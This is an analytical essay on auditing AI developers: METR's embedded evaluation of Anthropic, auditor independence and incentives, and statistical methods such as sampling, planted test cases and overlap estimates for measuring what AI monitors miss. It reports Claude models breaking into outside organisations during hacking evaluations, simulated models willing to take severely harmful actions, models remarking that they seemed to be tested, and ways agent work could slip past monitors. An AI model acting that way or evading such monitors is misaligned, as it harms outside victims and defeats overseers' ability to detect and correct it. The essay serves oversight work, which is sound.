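In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator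 implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement was consistent with that indicator, and a law against false statements would probably not apply to it. Only someone who read the private report could see what the statement left out.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models and did not say it had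 observed the acceleration in current ones. The timing alone does not show that METR's review influenced the decision.

#### The check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. In September, Anthropic had named this division as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development, and had said embedded evaluators would monitor such measurements.

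The company may have had a reasonable explanation, such as lack of time or sensitive data. Outsiders know about the change only because METR disclosed it. A regulator reading an evaluator's report should therefore also ask for the original plan, because a company without a veto can still avoid an unwelcome finding by narrowing the questions.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's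 own risk assessment team, and that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

| Engagement | What METR could examine at Anthropic | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February to March pilot | Its most capable internal model, with raw reasoning; non-public information on AI use and monitoring | No veto; could redact its own information or leave silently |
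| 20 October review | The internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction; used neither |
| 5 November assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's risk team | No veto over risk analysis; can require certain redactions |

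The October review came out after the announcement, but METR had agreed to it earlier, under the old terms.

Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators on the grounds that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Embedded evaluators can see that material and publish their reasoning about it. The company wants them to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

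Time inside a company also helps with questions that a short test cannot settle. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a few days with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, given how often the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. An embedded team could run those experiments and study how the model behaves in ordinary internal use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

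According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that a good assessment depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An embedded team's tests may be hard to repeat because another evaluator would need the same access to Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Whether Accenture meets the independence requirement depends on what counts as dependence. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business customers and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture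 has annual revenue of around $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic's business, but publishing a damaging report about a product it helps to sell would be against its commercial interest.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which appeared a month before the detailed terms. Gyges argues that METR has too many ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

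Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify it under the independence rules for financial auditors, which cover personal relationships as well as money. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

METR has mainly handled conflicts of interest by disclosing them. During the autumn assessment, one member of its team had been in job talks with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Accounting standards are stricter, requiring an auditor in job talks with a client to report them promptly and leave the engagement until the talks are over. METR could adopt that rule now, without a law requiring it.

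METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. Gyges considers tokens equivalent to money. METR says it used most of the tokens it received for the autumn assessment to analyse data, which makes them more like a photocopier that an audited company lends to its auditor than like a payment. METR could still become dependent on Anthropic if it needed free tokens for its other research. Gyges also traces indirect funding. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

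The staffing objection is easier to quantify. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes that only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands, so six embedded evaluators could review only a small part of what those people and their agents do. Two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant with several hundred workers face the same problem. They manage by choosing what to look at, relying on records the plant has to keep, and calling on specialists at the regulator. METR's team has fewer specialists to call on, and no law specifies what Anthropic must record.

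The strongest of Gyges's objections is that companies can revoke an evaluator's access. Anthropic can stop working with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, and its October review was unflattering. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but it is less useful for predicting what METR would do if a finding threatened a product launch. A regulator also cannot infer from it how a different evaluator would behave, or how a company less willing than Anthropic to accept criticism would respond.

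As Gyges argues, embedded evaluators therefore lack the authority of bank supervisors, so Amodei's comparison fails on that point. Embedding is still useful because METR's reports give regulators information they would otherwise lack, including that the public account of Anthropic's monitoring was too favourable. Regulators can use that information while bearing in mind that METR collected it with Anthropic's consent.

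### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord calls for outside auditors without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, so her proposals deserve some caution, but she is right about the gap. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out its riskiest systems, and still claim to have kept its promise.

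She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She also says that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance firms understand internal controls, and that neither kind of expertise is enough for a full assessment.

The incentive problem would remain even with full disclosure. Suppose an auditor has found something serious. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by p, and the client's future business is worth V. If the auditor hides the finding, there is a chance c that someone repeats the check and exposes it, which costs the auditor a penalty S. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly when

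c × S > p × V

If an honest report raises an auditor's chance of losing a $2 million client by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If someone repeats 5% of checks, the penalty for dishonesty has to exceed $12 million to outweigh that cost. A penalty above $200,000 would be enough if an outside body assigned auditors and repeated 20% of the checks, and an honest report added only 2 percentage points to the chance of losing the work. Most auditors also care about their reputation and about doing the job properly, so the real thresholds should be lower.

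Paying METR from a central fund would do little to change this calculation, since METR takes no cash from Anthropic and stands to lose access instead. The equivalent reform for such an evaluator would be a right of access that the company could not withdraw in response to a bad report. A weaker reform would require the company to tell the regulator whenever it ended or narrowed an evaluator's work, and why. Under a similar rule, listed companies in the United States must already disclose a change of financial auditor within four business days, along with certain recent disagreements with the former auditor.

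### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors are hired comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

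The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the existing one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually soon afterwards and at the same spot in the plant.
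- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The repeat checks also showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors whom the plants had chosen reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. By these figures, the audits hid nearly nine in ten violations. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing passing results.

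Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement probably didn't come just from the new system attracting more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

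The researchers introduced the changes all at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. A government that copied random assignment but skipped the repeat checks might get a much smaller effect.

#### How much would transfer to AI

Some parts would transfer well. A second evaluator could recount the agent sessions that had no monitoring record, or recheck how many flags were waiting for review. Both counts have a correct value, as the concentration of dust in a chimney does.

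Judgements about risk are harder to check than counts and dates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that can be clearly verified or refuted, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. If two evaluators disagreed about whether Anthropic's misalignment risk was low, a regulator couldn't tell which was wrong, and paying them for agreeing would encourage them to copy each other. This is a reason to start repeat checks with counts and dates. It is also a reason to redact less, because researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods.

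Random assignment requires a pool of auditors, but few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer's monitoring, and excluding those with commercial or personal ties to the developer could leave one or two. A newly assigned auditor would also have to learn the company's infrastructure, and could miss some flaws that are visible only to people who know it well. As a compromise, an evaluator who already knows the company could do the main assessment, and the regulator could randomly assign a second one to repeat part of it.

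### Inspecting the auditors

In financial auditing, listed companies in the United States pay their own auditors, but a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Every year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, and the SEC oversees it.

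The same law took the choice of auditor away from the executives whose accounts the auditor checks and gave it to a committee of independent directors, which also pays and oversees the auditor. Audit firms cannot sell certain consulting services to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must rotate off after five years. The board committee in the White House Accord receives the auditor's report, but the Accord does not give it the power to choose the auditor.

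In 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't because their governments refused access. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. The countries that refused access may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with auditors doing better work when someone might check it.

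Firms can also game inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect. They used the lists to review and revise their files before the inspections.

A similar board for AI could read evaluators' unredacted reports and working papers. For METR's November assessment, inspectors bound by secrecy could examine the evidence that Anthropic removed, decide whether it supports METR's estimate, and publish their verdict without revealing the evidence. They could start with METR's table of redactions. They could also check whether the redactions protected competitive secrets, which only Anthropic judges at present.

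The board would need enough technical staff to disagree with METR, and its review would be limited by what the original audit covered. An inspector can see from the working papers that an evaluator never asked about a particular computing cluster, but can't learn from them what happened on it.

### Which failures the engagements exposed

METR's work has exposed coverage gaps, sometimes indirectly. The labelling flaw at Anthropic could have let agents' work bypass its monitors. Anthropic also discovered its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, so the request exposed a gap before METR had read them. But evaluators miss gaps outside their assignment. During METR's pilot, Anthropic's contractors were still using Claude without its biological-weapons classifiers, but the pilot was about rogue agents, so METR had no reason to examine the contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed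 the gap in August and, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

METR found that monitoring varied in quality across four companies and was weaker at Anthropic than the public evidence suggested. None of its conclusions includes an estimate of recall, the share of serious incidents that monitors catch, so a regulator still could not tell whether Anthropic's monitors catch 30% of them or 90%.

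The published conclusions also did not include a count of dropped alarms. Embedded evaluators are well placed to produce one, since they could follow a queue of flags from week to week and ask reviewers about the cases they closed, but METR's autumn team was studying the pace of research.

The engagements came closer to exposing missing reports. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and had left the uncertainty of an acceleration estimate out of its public statement. Both findings concerned Anthropic's risk assessments. The published reviews do not identify an incident that Anthropic knew about and concealed. METR's agreements might have prevented it from describing one in detail, though in November it could at least have disclosed that Anthropic had removed something important to METR's conclusions.

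METR did not test for falsified records in any of its Anthropic reviews. In October its reviewers worked from a report Anthropic had written, and in November its analysts used data Anthropic had supplied. If someone had altered those data before METR arrived, the 15 interviews might have revealed the change, but only if an interviewee knew about it and mentioned it.

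## Sampling records and planting test cases to estimate what monitoring misses

An auditor can estimate recall, the share of incidents that monitoring catches, in two direct ways. One is to read a random sample of the records that the monitors passed as harmless. The other is to plant known examples of bad activity and count how many the monitors flag. Both methods depend on an accurate list of where to look. Anthropic's search for break-ins in the summer of 2026 went wrong because its list was incomplete.

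### Flagged and unflagged records

Suppose a developer's monitors raised 5,000 flags last year and reviewers closed them all as false alarms. An auditor picks 200 of the flags at random, reads the transcripts and concludes that reviewers wrongly dismissed six, or 3%. That rate suggests about 150 wrong dismissals in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 320.

Sampling closed flags is a good way to measure how often reviewers dismiss correct ones. Anthropic said in August that it was tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, after its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on training tasks. An auditor could sample flags closed before and after such a change to see whether it worked.

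An auditor cannot find missed incidents by reviewing closed flags, because those incidents never produced a flag. The auditor has to read unflagged records to find any of the 16 incidents that the first developer's monitors missed in the earlier example.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one record. Attackers can spread an operation over many requests, so for customer misuse it makes more sense to sample accounts and read a month of each one's activity. For internal agents, the natural unit is usually a whole session.

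### What a clean sample proves

An auditor reads n unflagged records, chosen at random, and finds no incidents. If the true share of missed incidents is p, the chance that one random record is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a completely clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

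p ≈ 3/n

Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%, but has not shown that it is zero.

For AI monitoring, the bound can still allow many missed incidents because developers run so many sessions. If a sample of 3,000 records contains no missed incidents, the share of all records that contain one is estimated to be below 0.1%. For a developer that ran 10 million sessions, that could still mean up to 10,000 missed incidents.

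The rule also gives the sample size needed to find a missed incident. If the monitors missed 100 incidents in those 10 million sessions, the rate is one in 100,000, and the auditor needs about 300,000 random records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A person working full time and reading one transcript a minute would need about two and a half years to read them all.

Statisticians have criticised treating the upper bound as the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately conservative bound can backfire when used in a later decision, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" by using all the available information. Suppose two companies each ran 10 million sessions. One gives its auditor 300,000 records and the other gives 3,000, and neither sample contains a missed incident. The upper bounds are 100 missed incidents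 for the first company and 10,000 for the second. A regulator who ranked the companies by those bounds would treat the second as a hundred times more dangerous, when the only known difference is the sample size.

The alternative is to start from an estimate based on past incidents and similar companies, then update it with the sample. That makes better use of what the regulator knows, but someone has to choose the starting estimate, and a developer would have reason to argue for a low one. The regulator should probably publish its starting estimate alongside the simple bound, so readers can see how much the assumption matters.

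### Looking where incidents are likely

An auditor can read fewer records by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the records into groups and sampling some groups more heavily than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed incidents are in a high-risk group of 200,000 sessions, a rate of one in 2,500. Reading about 7,400 random records from that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed incident, and would take one person about three weeks.

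In this sample, the auditor reads one session in 27, so each incident found represents about 27 in the group. If the auditor finds three, the estimate is 81, but the 95% interval is wide, roughly 17 to 240, because so few were found.

The same weighting should apply to a developer's own counts. Anthropic's fuller monitor, which reads prompts as well as output, examined 0.2% of some internal traffic in the period covered by *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One incident caught there would represent about 500, before allowing for incidents the monitor read but missed. According to the report, roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agent software reached that monitor at some point. Anthropic has since expanded its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so the weights have probably changed. To interpret a count of flagged incidents, a regulator needs the sampling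 rate for each type of traffic.

The high-risk sample provides almost no information about the other 20 incidents, which are among the 9.8 million ordinary sessions, about one in every 490,000. Sampling another 7,400 records from those sessions would give a 1.5% chance of finding at least one of the incidents. A 95% chance would require about 1.4 million records.

In practice the auditor would not know that the split was 80 to 20. If the split were reversed, with only 20 incidents in the high-risk group, the same 7,400 records would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one. The choice of groups therefore matters as much as the sample size. Auditors often have some basis for choosing. For example, Anthropic considers hacking tests unusually likely to produce harmful behaviour, because they reward a model for persistence and working around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands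 of times. An auditor should still reserve part of the sample for sessions that nobody considers risky.

The developer should hand over the complete list of sessions before the auditor generates the random numbers used to select the sample. If staff knew the selection before handing over the list, they could edit the chosen records or find reasons why some were unavailable.

### Mistakes by the readers

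These calculations assume that readers recognise every incident in the sample. If they recognise only a share s of them, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). If readers catch 70%, the sample must grow from 300,000 to about 430,000 to give the same assurance.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An auditor's reader in the example above would see a real incident once in 100,000 transcripts. The auditor can estimate s by mixing known incidents into the pile, which may also keep the readers alert.

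False positives, in contrast, inflate the estimate. If readers wrongly call one harmless record in 10,000 an incident, a sample of 300,000 produces about 30 false finds alongside roughly three real ones. Without a second review, an auditor would overestimate missed incidents about tenfold. The second reader should not know the first reader's verdict.

AI models can read much faster than people, and they would have to do most of the reading for samples of this size. But if the reviewing model shares the monitor's blind spots, s could be close to zero for the incidents the monitor missed, and a larger sample would not help. The auditor should use a model from a different developer if security allows, and have people check part of its work.

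### Planted test cases

An auditor inserts known examples of bad activity and counts how many the monitors flag. These planted test cases avoid the search for rare events, because the auditor already knows where they are.

The team that runs the monitors is a poor choice to write the test cases, since it would tend to think of the behaviour it already looks for. An outside evaluator or a regulator could write them, with help from a few of the company's engineers on file formats and internal systems. They could draw on past incidents, including those at other companies, and on the findings of red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A METR employee who red-teamed Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March found several new vulnerabilities, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company has patched some of them. Red-teaming shows that the monitors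 can be evaded, and planting cases based on its findings would show how often they still fail after a patch.

Realistic cases are hard to write by hand. In Anthropic's four break-ins, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the harmful steps were mixed in with a lot of ordinary activity. A model could generate the cases instead. Anthropic built simulated versions of its own and other companies' incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Transcripts from runs like these could serve as planted cases. But Anthropic is cautious about how well simulated behaviour reflects real-world behaviour, and the same caution applies to a monitor's score on simulated transcripts.

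Secrecy matters because people and software can behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected test conditions and reduced pollution only then. An auditor can make planted cases harder to recognise by running them through ordinary accounts and spreading them over several weeks. One or two senior people at the company have to know about the test so they can stop staff calling the police or cutting off a real customer. The cases should use fake credentials and targets the auditor controls. Before the test starts, the auditor can leave a sealed list of the cases with the regulator so nobody can later drop those with bad results.

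The company may use the results to improve its monitors, which is desirable, but the monitors will then do better on the test cases already used than on new ones. The auditor therefore has to write new cases for each round.

#### Calculating recall

Suppose the monitors read 60 planted cases and flag 48:

recall ≈ flagged cases ÷ cases read = 48 ÷ 60 = 80%

The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method for proportions, is roughly 68% to 88%. With four times as many cases and the same observed proportion, it would narrow to about 75% to 85%.

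What the test measures depends on how the auditor inserts the cases. Sending them directly to the monitor measures recall. Placing them in live traffic measures coverage and recall together, because the monitor may never read some of them. If the auditor planted 60 sessions in traffic where the monitor reads 0.2%, there would be an 89% chance that it read none of them. The auditor would then be wrong to report that the monitor's recall was zero, although the company would still have missed the incidents.

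Live cases can also test the steps after flagging. If reviewers escalate 36 of the 48 flagged cases, the escalation rate is 75%. A regulator could then estimate most of the unknowns in the earlier formula relating reported incidents to actual ones.

The estimate holds only for incidents like the planted ones. The first developer in the earlier example flagged 16 real incidents. If its recall on planted cases were 80%, a regulator would estimate that 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 incidents had occurred in the monitored activity, and the confidence interval for recall would give a range of 18 to 24. But the monitors caught only half of the real incidents, so the true number was 32. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases the auditor planted, not for a difference in recall between planted and real incidents.

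A regulator should ask for recall on each type of case and treat any overall figure with suspicion. Suppose the 60 cases included 40 blatant ones, of which the monitors flagged 38, and 20 subtle ones, of which they flagged 10. Recall is 95% for blatant cases and 50% for subtle ones. If four in five real incidents are subtle, overall recall is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%, well below the 80% measured across the 60 cases. The proportion of real incidents that are subtle is also uncertain, because monitors tend to miss subtle incidents.

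### Covert tests at airports

For years, inspectors have tested airport security by covertly trying to carry fake bombs or weapons through checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 such tests. The screeners caught three, a recall of about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%. Airports' ordinary records from screening millions of passengers had not shown how poor detection was. The inspectors may have known more about screening than a typical smuggler, so the figure probably applies best to well-prepared attackers.

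Airports also use a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system then reveals whether it was artificial. This produces far more tests than inspectors could carry out in person. But it measures only whether the screener notices the image, not what happens when someone has to search the bag.

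Who runs the tests seems to affect the results. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that airport screeners had tended to do worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when their own airport's staff did. AI developers that write and run their own planted tests may also get flattering results, even if no one intends to cheat.

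Finding weaknesses did not ensure that anyone fixed them. In 2019 the same office found that since 2015 the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, had put nine vulnerabilities identified in covert tests through its formal process for fixing them. By September 2018 the process had resolved none. An AI regulator that orders planted tests should also set a date for repeating any that the monitors fail.

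### Published figures for Anthropic's monitors

The appendix on internal use in Anthropic's August Risk Report has a subsection of about three pages on evaluations of the company's automated offline monitors. Anthropic has since published results for several other detection systems.

The most precise of these concern customer misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. A short added instruction prompts the model to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

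On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, not recall. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of serious misuse and all its high-priority flags are correct. Self-assessment would then catch 94% of that 80%, or about 75% of all serious misuse, plus an unknown share of the 20% that the classifier missed. Its true recall could therefore be between 75% and 95%. Incidents that outsiders found independently would provide a better test, because their selection would not depend on either system.

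Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that self-assessment adds something to the older methods, and that those methods had been missing serious cases. At the 1% false-positive rate, 10 million harmless conversations would still produce 100,000 false flags, so Anthropic needs the priority scores to decide which flagged conversations people read.

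For its break-ins, Anthropic tested whether several systems would have caught the behaviour:

| System | Result on the known incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers for autonomous use of products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
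| New offline monitors that read written reasoning | Would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failures, one of which involved the incident that concerned it most. But three incidents are too few for a useful estimate of recall. A system that catches only 37% of such incidents would still catch all three 5% of the time. Some of the monitors were also new, and their designers could have had these incidents in mind. An outside evaluator could get a stronger result by testing the same systems on cases their designers had never seen.

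### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic began looking for break-ins on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, and began contacting the three organisations that Claude had broken into. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

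Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of which were attacks on the same organisation. Searching every run was the right choice, because a random sample would have needed about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of including even one of the six.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search so many transcripts quickly. The search missed a set that staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Claude had internet access in those transcripts too, and they included the fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

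The error was in the sampling frame, the full list of records from which an auditor draws a sample. Anthropic's frame contained the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it wrongly left out one set of runs. An auditor cannot select a run outside the frame, however large the sample. Even reading all 141,006 transcripts in the frame twice would not have uncovered the January break-in. The 3/n rule would not have helped either, because it gives a bound only for the list that the auditor sampled.

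Risk-based sampling might have made the break-ins harder to find. All four happened in environments from the same partner, where an error had left internet access open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the error until July. An auditor who had asked them before then which tests could reach the internet would probably have put these tests in the low-risk group.

Anthropic's third search covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as the first. It included everything from the Frontier Red Team, along with training environments, logs from sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs such as public web addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported the results when Anthropic published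 them on 9 September. The search found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

The wider list largely corrects the original mistake. Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the method works, because a search with 50% recall would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The company could test the automated scan by sampling the roughly 472 million transcripts it rejected. But even if a random sample of 300,000 contained no incidents, the upper bound for all the rejected transcripts would be about 4,700 incidents, so planted cases would probably be more informative.

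A regulator would also have been wrong to take the September statement about severity to mean that nothing else had happened. On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, including one in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considered these actions significantly less severe than the break-ins, so they do not contradict the September statement.

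An audit that samples only flags can miss a gap in monitoring. Roughly 50,000 contractors used Claude without its biological-weapons classifiers, in about 133 million exchanges. Because the system logged no flags from them, an auditor who sampled flags would have found none of these exchanges. An auditor who sampled stored transcripts could have found the gap if the list of transcripts included the contractors' traffic. The Next Web judged this gap more serious than the rise in the misalignment rating, which received most of the press coverage.

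The most useful question a regulator can ask about any search is how the company built the list of records it searched. The July disclosure gave an exact number of runs but not their dates, the models involved or the types of evaluation. With those details, an outsider could have compared the list with a calendar of model tests and asked why some tests were missing from the list.

### Using planted cases to test the list

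An auditor can also use planted cases to test whether the sampling frame, the developer's list of sessions, is complete. The auditor runs 60 harmless sessions across different teams, tools and computing clusters, keeps a private record of them, and later checks how many appear in the list. If three are missing, the auditor can find out what they have in common. If all 60 appear, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5% of similar sessions are missing from the list. This test covers only systems that the auditor knows about and can use, so proving that the list is complete requires evidence of what the developer's computers ran.

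Planting incidents can also detect some missing reports. Because the regulator knows which incidents are planted, it can let the company's process run through to the official filing without being misled by it. If the company conceals one in four of the incidents it detects, and five of the detected incidents are planted, there is a 76% chance that it conceals at least one planted incident and is caught. The method fails if staff can tell planted incidents from real ones, which they often could after a full investigation, because a real incident usually has a real victim.

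Planted cases can expose falsified records in a similar way, since the auditor has an original to compare with the version in the company's files. A changed or deleted copy would be strong evidence of falsification. An intact copy proves less, because someone who wants to hide a particular incident can alter that incident's file and leave the planted ones alone.

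## Comparing company records with incidents discovered outside

A regulator can collect reports of real incidents from victims, other companies, police, researchers and government testers, then check whether and when the developer recorded each incident. Real incidents avoid a limitation of planted test cases, which are only as realistic as their designers can make them.

The regulator should obtain the developer's list of incidents, with the original date of every entry, before showing it the outside list. Otherwise, the company could open a file for each incident on the outside list. An auditor then searches the developer's logs for activity that matches each outside incident, using details both sides would have, such as times, account names, stolen passwords and server addresses.

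| What the auditor finds | Failure |
|---|---|
| No log of the activity, or a log that no monitor examined | Coverage gap |
| A monitor examined the activity and did not flag it | Missed detection |
| A flag from before the outside report, but no proper investigation or action | Dropped alarm |
| A confirmed incident that the company reported late or not at all | Missing report |
| A company record that contradicts the outsider's copy | Possibly a falsified record |

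In many cases, regulators can tell whether the company's monitoring caught an incident by checking when the company opened its file. If it did so only after a victim called, the monitoring missed the incident, however thorough the file is.

### The overlap estimate

The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has found. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

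Suppose the company lists 30 incidents, outsiders list 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Then

estimated recall = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

If the outsiders' 20 incidents are typical, the company has recorded about 60% of all incidents. Since it has recorded 30, the total would be about 50. The two lists contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 more would remain undiscovered. The 95% confidence interval for the share the company recorded is wide, from about 39% to 78%, which puts the total anywhere from 38 to 78.

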